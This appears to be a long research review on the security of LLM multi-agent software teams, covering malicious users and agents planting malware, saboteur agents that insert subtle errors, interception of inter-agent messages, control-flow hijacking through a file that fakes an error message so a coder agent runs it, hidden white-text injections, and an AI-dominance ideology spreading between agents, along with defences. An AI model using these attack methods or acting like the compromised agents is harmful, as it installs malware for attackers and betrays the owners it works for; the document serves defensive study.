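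Compromising the design phase did little harm. On ChatDev, attacks through that phase had a success rate close to zero, while attacks through the testing phase had the highest rate of any single phase. On MetaGPT, the coding phase was the most dangerous to compromise and the design phase the least. Coding was also the most dangerous on AgentVerse, where design and testing were about equal.

Wang and colleagues conclude that teams need strict security checks in the later phases. I think the risk depends on who can write the final code. ChatDev's testing phase includes a programmer that fixes what the tester finds, and Wang and colleagues count this programmer as a testing agent, so their compromised testing phase includes the last agent to change the program. A tester that can only run code and report on it, like the one in the Bowers experiment, might do much less damage.

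Design agents have less influence over the code. MetaGPT has three of them, so an attack on its design phase compromises most of the team, but this was still the least effective single-phase attack. On ChatDev, a malicious design agent has to get its task into the short solution that is passed to the coding phase. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) found a similar pattern on ChatDev with GPT-4o. Intercepting the messages of the chief executive and the chief product officer achieved nothing, but intercepting those of the chief technology officer and the programmer worked.

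The near-zero result also somewhat supports the idea that broadcasting makes ChatDev vulnerable. The attack succeeded in 93% of cases when every agent could read the attacker's text as part of the user's order, and in almost none when only the design agents had it.

A team made up entirely of malicious agents was not the worst case on any of the three frameworks. On ChatDev, compromising coding and testing together worked less well than compromising testing alone. Wang and colleagues offer two reasons. Testing agents remember what earlier phases produced, so a build-up of malicious material may trigger the model's safety training. More generally, each compromised agent has two conflicting tasks, the user's and the attacker's, and adding more compromised agents may make the team less likely to finish the attacker's task.

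The conflict seems the better explanation. Malicious material also builds up on ChatDev when the user is malicious, and the team avoided writing malicious code in only 1.7% of those cases. There the malicious task is part of the user's request, so the agents have no conflicting instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation directly, but the result matters for security testing, because a test that compromises every agent at once, on the assumption that this is the worst case, would underestimate the risk.

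### A warning added to the prompt

The defence is a set of written rules that agents must check each requirement against before writing any code. The rules forbid sending private data out of the program, contacting web addresses or showing adverts unrelated to the task, self-copying code, and deleting files after encrypting them or locking the screen. An agent that finds such code must point it out and remove or neutralise it, or stop working.

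The defender puts this text somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the user is malicious, it goes in the agents' profiles, and if the agents are malicious, the honest user adds it to the order. The table shows the attack success rates before and after the text is added. The "after" rates are calculated from the reductions that Wang and colleagues report.

| Framework | Malicious user (%) | Reduction (points) | Malicious agents (%) | Reduction (points) |
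|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93 → 20 | 73 | 71 → 26 | 45 |
| MetaGPT | 45 → 5 | 40 | 84 → 77 | 7 |
| AgentVerse | 71 → 22 | 49 | 45 → 3 | 42 |

The paper gives the reductions with a percent sign, including 73% for the success rate on ChatDev, but they must be percentage points. The share of ChatDev cases that avoided malicious code was 1.7% before the defence and rose "by 72%". If these were relative changes, that share would rise to only 2.9% and successes would fall to 25%. The remaining 72% of cases would contain malicious code that failed, compared with about 5% before. If the changes are in percentage points, the share that avoided malicious code rises to about 74%, successes fall to 20%, and the failures stay at around 6%.

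The same arithmetic shows that AgentVerse's low attack success rate with malicious agents was partly due to malicious code that did not work. The defence raised the share of cases that avoided malicious code by 62 percentage points and left 3% of attacks successful, so at most 35% could have avoided it beforehand. Since 45% of attacks succeeded without the defence, at least 20% of cases must have contained malicious code that failed.

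Wang and colleagues conclude that malicious agents are harder to defend against than malicious users, because a user has to restrain them from outside. The main evidence comes from MetaGPT. On AgentVerse, however, the warning prevented 93% of otherwise successful attacks by malicious agents, but only 69% of those by a malicious user.

MetaGPT's routing weakens malicious instructions in the user's request, and it may explain the exception by weakening protective ones too. If only the product manager receives the request, the compromised engineer may never read a warning attached to it.

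When the user was malicious, warning only the agents in the right phase worked nearly as well as warning all of them. The most valuable agents to protect were the design agents on MetaGPT, the testing agents on ChatDev and the coding agents on AgentVerse. The MetaGPT result fits the idea that the first agents determine whether a malicious requirement goes any further.

The test was easy for the defence, whose rules closely match the 12 behaviours in the attack. The experiment therefore shows little about kinds of malicious code that the rules don't mention, such as a weakened access check. Wang and colleagues also didn't adapt the attack's text after adding the rules, although tailoring the attack to the security agent made a large difference in the Bowers experiment. Several rules forbid only what is unrelated to the user's task, so an attacker could claim that the malicious part is related.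 Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* that a harmful purpose in cybersecurity is often hard to see once a request consists of technical details.

The results for malicious agents are probably optimistic for another reason. These agents were ordinary models with a harmful paragraph in their profiles, so a warning in a second paragraph could counteract it. An attacker who supplies the whole agent could make it ignore the warning.

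The rules might also block legitimate work. They ban sending personal data outside the program through any channel, but the web shop's checkout page has to send card details to a payment company. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the defended teams refused harmless requests.

*SkillShield* (2026) suggests that security prompts can cause few refusals of harmless tasks, depending on their rules. It tested such prompts on six models with 731 harmless software tasks, counting only refusals on safety grounds. Five existing defences caused none, and rules written in advance, which mostly named specific command patterns, caused refusals in 0.11 to 0.14% of tasks on average. Broader principles derived from past failures caused more, and one set led the model Qwen3 to refuse 16.3% of tasks. Wang and colleagues' rules are also broad, and nobody has tested them this way.

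### Weak models fail more often than they refuse

Wang and colleagues also ran the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with 13 different models and concluded that more advanced models are mostly more vulnerable. The table shows nine of the models, and its last column is 100% minus the sum of the first two.

| Model | Attack succeeded (%) | Avoided malicious code (%) | Malicious code that failed (%) |
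|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 87.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| o3 | 81.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2 | 7.1 | 23.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-16k | 62.9 | 4.8 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 9.6 | 48.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 4 Sonnet avoided malicious code about equally often, in 9.6% and 8.3% of cases. Attacks succeeded about half as often with Llama, almost entirely because more of its malicious code didn't work. Llama's 9.6% may overstate how often it refused, because the figure includes programs that left out the malicious part, and a weak model may well forget part of long instructions.

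None of the 13 models avoided malicious code in more than 18.6% of cases. A model's ability mostly affects whether the malicious part works, as the three Llama models clearly show, although GPT-4o-mini had a higher success rate than OpenAI's stronger o3. A team that uses a weak model for safety will get malware that doesn't work, and its honest users will get worse software.

Other researchers had seen this pattern in single agents. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that ask models for malicious code, reports that more capable models such as GPT-4 wrote more effective harmful software in the 2024 RedCode benchmark. It also reports that 11 models refused an average of 28.71% of requests in RMCBench, another 2024 test.

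That refusal rate is higher than any in the ChatDev comparison, but the two tests used different requests. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) warns against comparing refusal rates across collections of prompts, because a single average can mix requests that models treat very differently. An average over the 12 behaviours has the same problem, since it gives an advert as much weight as ransomware.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest recent evidence comes from *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026), which tested Codex, Cursor and Claude Code with malicious requests submitted as issues in a project's tracker. The results therefore do not translate directly to a malicious customer or a team of agents. Overall, 66.5% of the requests got past every safeguard. The underlying model refused the rest, and the safeguards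 in the surrounding software stopped none.

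## One compromised agent among teammates

Wang, Huang and colleagues often let their attacker control a whole phase of the pipeline. A real attacker may control much less, for example only the web shop's coder, while the planner, reviewer and tester work honestly for the owner. Chu warns that a single compromised agent could take over an entire network, because agents trust their peers. How far the damage spreads could depend on the team's structure (which agents exchange work with each other) and on the message channel (what an agent can send).

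### Faulty coders in six frameworks

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a team's results worsen when one member makes deliberate mistakes. The final version appeared in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (released in 2022) and GPT-4o (2024).

The researchers made agents faulty in two ways. AutoTransform has a language model rewrite an agent's profile so that the agent appears to do its job while making mistakes that are hard to notice. AutoInject changes an agent's messages after they are written, without modifying the agent itself. By default, it alters a fifth of the lines in every message. The other agents did not know that a teammate was faulty.

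Six existing frameworks represented three team structures. In a linear team, work passes one way down a chain. In a flat team, all the agents talk to each other as equals. A hierarchical team has a higher-level agent above others that talk among themselves. The faulty agent was always one that did the main work, such as the coder.

Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points out of 100, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. These are averages over both models, both methods and four tasks: programming, maths, translation and judging texts. The largest loss was in programming, where it averaged 22.6 points across all the teams. For programming alone, the next table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that the GPT-3.5 teams solved when AutoInject altered the messages. Logic errors leave code that runs but gives wrong results, while syntax errors, such as a missing colon, stop it from running.

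| Framework | Structure | No errors | Logic errors | Points lost | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 50.0 | 26.8 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 76.2 | 40.9 | 35.3 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 32.9 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 30.4 | 28.7 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | 62.2 | 53.7 | 8.5 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 72.6 | 49.4 | 23.2 | 43.3 |

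With logic errors, the linear teams lost 29 points on average, the flat teams 32 and the hierarchical teams 16. The linear teams did no worse than the flat teams here, and much of the hierarchical teams' advantage comes from MAD, in which two agents debate and a judge gives the final answer. AgentVerse lost the same number of points as MetaGPT, although it started from a higher score.

Huang and colleagues think hierarchy did best because the higher-level agent sees several versions of the answer. This fits MAD well, whose judge always has an honest debater's program to compare with the faulty one. In a chain with one coder, the later agents see only one version and have to find the mistake themselves. If the explanation is right, the owner of the web shop would gain more from a second coder who writes the checkout page independently than from another manager. But the frameworks also differ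 in their prompts and roles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so structure may not explain all of the difference.

A smaller experiment came closer to changing only the structure. Four GPT-3.5 agents worked on 50 maths problems, either with one leader coordinating three workers or with everyone exchanging answers. The team with a leader fell from 18 correct answers to 15 with AutoTransform and 14 with AutoInject. The other team fell from 14 to 10 and 8. This agrees with the main result, but the two teams' losses differ by only one or two problems. The difference was clearer in a check with Llama 3.1 70B, where the hierarchical teams lost 9 and 21 points under the two methods and the others lost between 35 and 62.

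All of this assumes that the lead agent is not compromised. Teams performed worse when the faulty agent was the one directing the work. In MetaGPT, the team solved 22.0% of the programming problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty engineer. In Camel, the team solved 25.3% when the agent that gives instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent that follows them was. Huang and colleagues attribute all four results to AutoTransform, but 26.8% and 29.3% are identical to the AutoInject results in the table, so the comparison may mix the two methods.

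A faulty product manager did more damage than a faulty engineer here, whereas Wang, Huang and colleagues found that compromised design agents did the least harm on MetaGPT. The attackers' goals probably explain the difference. A planner can ruin a program with one wrong sentence in the plan, but to add a particular card-copying function, it has to get the request past every later agent.

An ordinary compiler protected Self-collaboration almost completely from syntax errors. The system uses the compiler to make sure that its code runs, and syntax errors lowered its performance by 0.6 points, compared with 35.3 for logic errors. MAD performed better with syntax errors than without them. Huang and colleagues observed that an obvious mistake can prompt teammates to request a new version, which sometimes also fixes older mistakes.

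Small changes in many messages also did more damage than large changes in a few. With a fifth of the lines altered in a fifth of the messages, the average score was 60.6%. Tripling the share of altered messages lowered it to 47.5%, while tripling the share of altered lines lowered it to 53.8%.

A stronger model made the saboteur more effective too. With AutoTransform, the average loss over the four tasks was 11.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 18.2 for GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of their instructions to make mistakes and did what their teammates asked, while GPT-4o agents followed the harmful instructions more reliably.

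### An inspector that reads every message

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, looks for deliberate errors and rewrites the message if it finds any. The Challenger is an instruction added to every agent's profile to check incoming messages before doing its own work. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that Self-collaboration solved with GPT-3.5.

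| Defence | Healthy coder | Coder with AutoTransform | Coder with AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The paper's headline recovery figure of 96.4% is for both defences used together against AutoTransform. The Inspector alone recovered about 95% of the loss from AutoTransform and 76% of the loss from AutoInject. Neither defence noticeably lowered the score of a team with no compromised agent, but the Inspector adds a model call for every message.

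The Challenger's instructions state that a malicious agent is taking part, and the Inspector's state that there may be one, which gives these defenders a hint that a real team would lack. The scores count only solved problems, so a function that copies card details but leaves the checkout page working would not lower them. The results therefore don't show how often an Inspector would remove such a function.

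An Inspector also adds a risk. It can rewrite any message between agents, so an attacker who took it over would control the entire channel.

### Messages altered on the way to one agent

An attacker with a small part of that power can still do a lot of damage. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (February 2025), the attacker can read and change only the messages sent to one agent. All the agents keep their original profiles and tools. The attacker knows the task but not the team's structure or models.

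The attacker's own language model reads each intercepted message, judges how well its previous instruction worked and writes a new one. In the programming tests, the attacker tried to get the team to include a function that lists the files and folders in the computer's user directory, presented as a safety check. An attack succeeded if the function was in the final output. In a second test, on multiple-choice biology and physics questions, the attacker tried to get the team to submit a wrong answer. The agents in the main tests ran on GPT-4o. The table gives the range of success rates across two sets of questions or problems and two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel.

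| Structure | Programming (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 95–99 | 77–93 |
| Everyone connected | 92–96 | 44–73 |
| Tree | 90–95 | 41–52 |
| Random connections | 73–83 | 41–61 |

Team structure made a large difference when the attacker wanted a wrong answer, but only a small one when it wanted an additional function. The researchers suggest that teammates readily accept a function that does not interfere with the solution, but can easily notice and dispute a changed answer. A discussion among equals therefore protects the web shop much better against a broken checkout page than against a working one with an added function. The random teams did somewhat better on programming, but they had four agents, while the chain and the fully connected team had three each.

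The targeted agent's position could matter more than the team's structure. In the fully connected AutoGen team, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker altered the messages to the last speaker instead of the second. The attacker's tone mattered as well. In the tree structure, the most persuasive version, which claimed a manager's authority, succeeded about twice as often as the least persuasive one.

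The researchers also attacked two complete development frameworks. On MetaGPT, the function got into 76 to 100% of the programs, depending on the role and the set of tasks. On HumanEval, altering the product manager's messages worked 90.4% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the engineer's. Since the product manager receives the user's order, an attacker who changes that order is much like a malicious customer. Yet in the experiments by Wang, Huang and colleagues, malicious customers succeeded in only 45% of cases on MetaGPT. Those experiments used the weaker GPT-4o-mini, involved more harmful behaviour and defined success more strictly. Their attack text also stayed the same, while the attacker here could revise its instructions.

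On ChatDev, the attack failed when the compromised agent was the chief executive or the chief product officer. The researchers think this is likely because ChatDev's code fixes the goal and output of each phase. In the first phase, the agents may only decide what type of product to build, so they can't add a request for an additional function to the result. In the coding phase, the output is code, and attacks through the agents that work on it succeeded in 45 to 69% of cases.

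The researchers therefore suggest strict message formats as a defence, but note that these don't suit teams that need open discussion. A cryptographic signature on each message would also help against an attacker on the network, because the recipient could detect any change. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) point out in *MESA* that a signature confirms who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but that the sender may itself be compromised.

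### Structure and content together

Some connections in a team are much more dangerous than others. Li and colleagues corrupted the messages on individual connections in eight team structures, using open models and tasks from three fields. On average, a fifth of the connections accounted for more than half of the successful attacks.

Their method ranks connections before any attack, based on each connection's position, such as whether it is the only route between two agents, and how much the team's accuracy falls when empty filler replaces the messages on it. Li and colleagues argue that neither measure is enough alone, because a connection can lie on many routes and still carry only information that the recipient already has. In customer-service tasks, a detector on the highest-ranked fifth of connections prevented 32.2% of attacks, compared with 14.0% for a random fifth. This helps a defender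 who cannot check every connection, but about two thirds of the attacks still succeeded.

No structure is safest for every task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) tested teams with harmful requests instead of a compromised member. For harmful code requests, a chain produced harmful outcomes most often, at 42.5%, compared with 17.5% for a star, in which one central agent connects the others, and 20.6% for a fully connected team. The chain's agents refused at the planning stage in only 8.1% of the code cases. A likely reason is that a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification once it has passed through a design step. On a set of browser tasks, however, the star was the riskiest.

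Newer models resist openly harmful ideas from a teammate fairly well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents an ideology and the aim of spreading it, and allowed it only to send direct messages. They counted the ideology as having spread to a teammate if that teammate's memory file clearly promoted it by the end. An ideology of AI dominance over humans spread among agents using DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Benign causes, such as protecting whales, spread more easily. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread.

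Team structure also mattered here. When the infected agent could write to only one teammate, which could write to the rest, the ideology usually did not spread past that teammate. But Papadopoulos and colleagues had developed the messages by automated trial and error in a fully connected team, so messages developed for the longer route might spread better.

The experiment measured beliefs written in a memory file, not code. An attacker can present a malicious code change as a routine technical requirement, so it need not look like an ideology.

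### Findings and contracts instead of messages

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, AWS AI Labs, October 2026) removes free-form messages. Its Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol is for teams that build a whole software project in parallel. A leader divides the project into modules, which are separate files of code, and gives each worker its own modules. The workers may communicate only through two types of structured record, called artifacts, which the harness stores, checks and delivers.

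A Knowledge Artifact records something a worker has found out. In the paper's example, one worker discovers that a function for looking up a user's profile returns an empty value if the user doesn't exist. The worker writes this down as a claim and names the function it applies to. The worker can also attach a small test, called a witness, which the harness runs before accepting the artifact. If the witness disproves the claim, the harness rejects the artifact. When a second worker later opens the same function, the harness adds the finding to the text the second worker receives and marks it as checked or unchecked.

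In the web shop, a worker writing the checkout page would therefore learn about the empty value while reading the relevant code. With ordinary messages, it would have to remember a note it might have received an hour earlier. When a worker disputes a finding, the harness reruns the witness and stops delivering the finding if the witness fails.

A Contract Artifact records what one module must provide to others. In the paper's example, a worker declares a class (a template for objects) called Thing and states how other code can create and use it. The harness generates a stub, a placeholder with the right name and form but no working code. Two other workers can then write code that uses Thing before the first worker finishes it. When the first worker submits the module, the harness checks it against the contract without running the code.

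For example, if the contract specifies a field called "errors" and the finished class has only one called "_problems", the harness rejects the module. The worker must correct the code or revise the contract. After a revision, the workers that depend on the changed part cannot finish until they have read the new version. In runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on NL2Repo, a set of 104 library-building tasks, the harness rejected 16% of submissions.

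These checks test compatibility. The contract check compares names, parameters and types where it can determine them, but doesn't examine what the code does. A checkout module that took the promised inputs, returned the promised result and also copied the card number would pass.

### Twenty attacks with and without free messages

For the security test, Xue and colleagues compromised one worker and told it to pass a malicious instruction to its teammates. They built 20 cases from NL2Repo with five types of instruction, such as disabling a safeguard or skipping input validation. Each instruction described the change as necessary for the modules to work together. All the agents used Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, although much of the paper's other work used the newer Opus 4.8.

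| Outcome | Free messages | AECP |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction reached an honest worker | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An honest worker put the change into its code | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

With free messages, honest workers adopted the change in 8 of the 19 cases where it reached them. In the test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been immune to the idea of AI dominance. The two tests differ in many ways, but it seems plausible that a model that rejects an openly harmful idea will still accept a harmful change that looks like a compatibility requirement.

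Xue and colleagues ran each case three times and counted it as positive if adoption happened in any run, so the 40% adoption rate is the share of cases with at least one success in three runs, not the chance that a single attack succeeds. The eight positive cases could include 8 to 24 successful runs out of 60, or 13 to 40% per run. If all cases were equally vulnerable and the runs were independent, the rate per run would be about 16%, because $1-(1-0.16)^3$ is roughly 0.4.

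Twenty cases also leave a wide margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual normal approximation for such small tests. For 0 successes out of 20, that approximation gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval works better for small samples. With $n$ cases, an observed share $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

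For 8 out of 20, this gives a range of about 22 to 61%. For 0 out of 20, the upper limit can be calculated exactly. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no successes would be $(1-p)^{20}$. This falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval, when $p$ is about 17%. So no successes in 20 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

Both calculations treat the 20 cases as independent, but the cases share five types of instruction, and a model that accepts one request to skip validation may well accept the next. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger.

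However, the 17% does not apply to the route that Xue and colleagues tested. The compromised worker tried to send its instruction as a message, but AECP has no function for sending messages. Zero was the only possible result as long as the software worked as designed, so testing more cases would not have made the result more informative.

Xue and colleagues state that their cases did not include the remaining routes, instructions hidden in artifacts or in shared code, and that AECP should not count as a defence against them. Shared code is an obvious route because all the workers use one workspace. A later section covers how instructions spread through planted files.

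A compromised worker could also attack its teammates through Knowledge Artifacts, because the claim in each artifact is ordinary text. The harness shortens each finding to 280 characters on delivery, but that is enough for a false compatibility requirement. Findings don't need a witness, and 29% of those delivered were unchecked. The harness also forwards new findings to workers with related modules and shows them again when someone opens the relevant code, so a malicious finding might arrive at a more effective moment than a message would. A fair test would use an adaptive attack, in which the compromised worker writes artifacts designed for this system.

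### The effect on the team's work

Although AECP restricts communication, it raised the average share of hidden tests passed from about 0.41 for the free-message team to 0.52, a relative increase of 28.2%, across five models and three sets of project-building tasks. It also reduced the time taken by 16.5%.

The free-message team was a weak baseline, though, because adding teammates with unrestricted messages made the results worse than those of a single agent working alone, which scored 0.47. AECP scored 10.6% higher than the single agent and used 46% more tokens, the units of text that model users usually pay for. A third type of team, in which workers could not see each other's unfinished code and a manager combined the results, scored about 0.48 and took longer than AECP.

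The improvement probably comes from what AECP adds, not from the ban on messages. Xue and colleagues found that a team using ordinary messages used 26.8% of its tokens to find out things a teammate already knew and 22.2% to repair modules that did not fit together. Artifacts address both problems. Xue and colleagues did not test a team with both artifacts and free messages, so the effect of the ban alone is unknown. They argue that free messages would let agents make agreements that the harness cannot check.

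A single worker may be the best choice for small jobs. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the number of workers, it assigned only one to 39 of the 104 tasks. Those tasks took 46% less time than with three workers, and the score stayed the same. Using one worker also removes the risk of it infecting teammates, but leaves no teammate to correct its errors. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a single GPT-3.5 agent normally solved 58.4% of the programming problems. With AutoTransform it solved 3.9%, while teams with one faulty member still solved 44.9% on average.

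## Reports and requests that agents accept from one another

A team of agents can run an attacker's program even if no agent is malicious and nobody tampers with their code or messages. Agents usually accept a teammate's reports as true and often carry out its requests. An orchestrator that accepts a false report may order a dangerous step, and an agent may run a command for a peer that it would have refused from a user. Two groups of researchers measured these weaknesses in 2025. One gave whole teams of agents a hostile file or web page to read, and the other compared how agents responded to harmful requests from users, documents and other agents.

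### From a hostile file to an order

In ordinary software, programmers write the control flow, which is the order of a program's steps and the conditions under which each one runs. In many agent teams, the orchestrator works out the control flow during the job, based on the reports it receives. If $g$ is the user's goal, $r_1$ to $r_t$ are the reports so far and $O$ is the orchestrator, then the next agent $a_{t+1}$ and its instruction $u_{t+1}$ are

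$$(a_{t+1}, u_{t+1}) = O(g, r_1, \ldots, r_t).$$

Each report depends in turn on what the agent has just read. If agent $a_t$ reads a document $d_t$ while carrying out instruction $u_t$, its report is

$$r_t = a_t(u_t, d_t).$$

Whoever wrote the document therefore has some influence over the next step, despite having no authority over the team. Using this influence to cause a harmful step is called control-flow hijacking. If a team works in a fixed order, an attacker cannot change which agent acts next, but the text of a report can still affect what that agent does.

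The attack depends on the difference between data and metadata. A supplier's price list is data, and the web shop's planner has no reason to change its plans because a lamp's price has risen. A note that the file reader could not open the list is metadata, and the planner should react to it, perhaps by trying another tool. Both reach the planner as text in the same report. If the attacker writes data that looks like metadata, the planner may treat the contents of a file as information about how the job is going.

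Triedman and colleagues built their attack on this confusion. In the web shop, it would work as follows:

1. The owner asks the team to summarise a supplier's price list. The planner gives the job to a file reader, which can open files but cannot run them.
2. The file comes from an attacker. Its text imitates an error message and claims that the contents are only available if someone runs the file.
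3. The file reader takes the text for a real error and reports it to the planner.
4. The planner still needs the summary, so it tells the coder, which can run programs, to run the file.
5. The file contains the attacker's program, which now runs with the coder's permissions.

The file reader and the coder both followed their instructions. The planner made the bad decision, but it was trying to finish the job the owner had given it. Chu calls attacks like this emergent because the harm comes from a combination of authorised actions, not from any single one.

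The attacker's program runs during development, so the attacker may not need to leave anything in the final code. But a program with the coder's permissions could also change the checkout page directly, and the reviewer would attribute the change to the coder.

### Why the orchestrator is a confused deputy

Neither the attacker who wrote the price list nor the file reader has the right to run anything on the owner's computer. The planner has the authority to order a program to run, and it uses that authority to do what the attacker wants. This makes the planner a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

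Hardy's compiler received the file name directly from the user, so a more careful compiler could have checked whether that user had permission to write to that file. The planner, however, receives the attacker's text as a teammate's report, so the only permission it can check is the teammate's.

In a survey of 116 papers, Chu attributes every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives a stranger's text the authority that belongs to its principal. A principal is someone whose instructions the agent should follow, such as the owner of the shop. The term describes the result well, but the owner also needs to know where in the chain the text gained that authority. Here, the text gained it when the file reader turned the contents of a file into a report about the file.

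The harness could prevent this mistake because it can detect whether its own file tool failed. It could send that information to the planner in a separate field that no agent or document can write to. If the field showed that the tool had opened the file normally, an "error" in the text would be part of the file's contents. The field would not help with reports that only a language model can produce, such as an opinion on whether the code is safe.

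The planner also can't ignore error reports, because files really are damaged sometimes and recovering from such problems is one of the main reasons to have an orchestrator. The next section covers a similar problem caused by false errors from live services.

### How often the teams ran the code

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. The hostile content was in a local file or on a web page. They ran ten trials of each variant and counted an attack as successful only if the malicious code ran.

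The range of 45 to 64% for web pages comes from averages in the March 2025 version of the paper, which do not match the underlying results. For AutoGen, which the researchers tested with three orchestrators, the paper gives 58, 64 and 58%, but these are the averages for local files. The web results average 67, 70 and 77%. Recalculating the other two frameworks gives 53% for CrewAI and 49% for MetaGPT, so the correct range is 49 to 77%.

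According to the paper's current abstract, web attacks succeeded in 58 to 90% of trials with GPT-4o, depending on the orchestrator, and in every trial for some combinations of model and orchestrator. The GPT-4o figures are consistent with the recalculated range, which averages over several models.

Ten trials are too few to measure any single combination precisely. If an attack works in five of ten trials, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 24% to 76%. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 69%, because $0.69^{10}$ is roughly 2.5%. The averages are more reliable because they combine more trials, so the general finding that these teams ran code from a hostile web page about half the time or more does not depend on any one result.

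Older prompt-injection templates, which are standard texts telling an agent to abandon its task and follow new instructions, worked in only 0 to 1% of trials. In a team, the agent that reads the page may find such a command suspicious, and even if it obeys, it may have no tool for running code. The false error doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task. The agent only has to report what it found, and the orchestrator then chooses an agent with the right tool.

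The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompt injection, though, because Triedman and colleagues designed their attack for teams of agents, while the templates were general-purpose. The false error is itself a prompt injection in the broad sense, working through several agents. The 0 to 1% result therefore shows that old templates are a poor test of a team's security, not that prompt injection is harmless to teams.

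Others have built attacks of the same kind. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, introduces a set of working demonstrations. In one example it gives, a research assistant retrieves a malicious web page, and the attacker can then run any code on the user's machine. Demonstrations cannot show how often an attack would work, but these make it less likely that the earlier results were peculiar to one group's setup.

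### When one agent recognises the danger

In some of the trials by Triedman and colleagues, one agent recognised that the material was dangerous, but the team of agents ran the code anyway. An agent's refusal doesn't necessarily stop the team, because the orchestrator receives it as another report. An orchestrator that is good at recovering from failures may treat the refusal as a failure and try another way to finish the job.

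The effect of a refusal depends on a rule that the team's designer may never have written down. Suppose that $n$ agents could each be asked to run the file, and that each refuses with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the orchestrator keeps asking until someone agrees, the attack fails only when all of them refuse:

$$P(\text{attack fails}) = q^n.$$

If all the agents have to consider the request and a single refusal ends the job, the attack fails unless all of them agree:

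$$P(\text{attack fails}) = 1-(1-q)^n.$$

If three agents each refuse 80% of the time, the first rule, which needs all three to refuse, stops 51% of attacks, and the second, which needs only one refusal, stops 99%. Adding a fourth agent would make the first team less safe and the second team safer. These figures assume that the agents decide independently. Real agents do not, especially if they use the same model, so the true difference would probably be smaller.

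A veto would also let an agent stop the job every time it wrongly refuses a harmless request, which would annoy some owners enough that they would turn the veto off. A compromise would be to let the orchestrator work around ordinary failures but require it to stop and ask the owner when an agent reports a security problem. Agents would need to report the two differently, for example in separate fields that the harness can read.

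The trials also show why testing each agent on its own is not enough. A tester could give the file reader a thousand hostile files and find that it only reports their contents and never follows their instructions. A separate test might show that the coder runs files when the planner asks, as it is supposed to. Both agents would pass, because the failure appears only when the planner acts on the reader's report and tells the coder to run a file. A useful test would give the hostile file to the whole team and check whether the code ran on the computer.

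### Requests from a user, a document and a peer

The second experiment, from July 2025, tested whether an agent is more likely to run malware when another agent asks it to. The researchers built three small applications around an agent that could run commands on a computer. Its instructions were to complete tasks "efficiently and securely".

In the first application, the attacker was the user and asked the agent to run the malware. In the second, an ordinary user asked a question about a collection of documents, one of which contained hidden instructions in tiny white text on a white background. The third involved the same kind of document but had two agents. The first agent read the document and could call the second, which had command-line access. An attack counted as successful if the malware ran and opened a connection to the attacker's machine. All the tests ran in isolated virtual environments.

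The published figures changed a lot between versions. An earlier version tested 17 models, and the current one tests 18, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column below comes from adding up the individual attempts in the current version.

| Source of the request | Models that ran the malware, earlier version | Models that ran the malware, current version | Attempts that succeeded, current version |
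|---|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
| Document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
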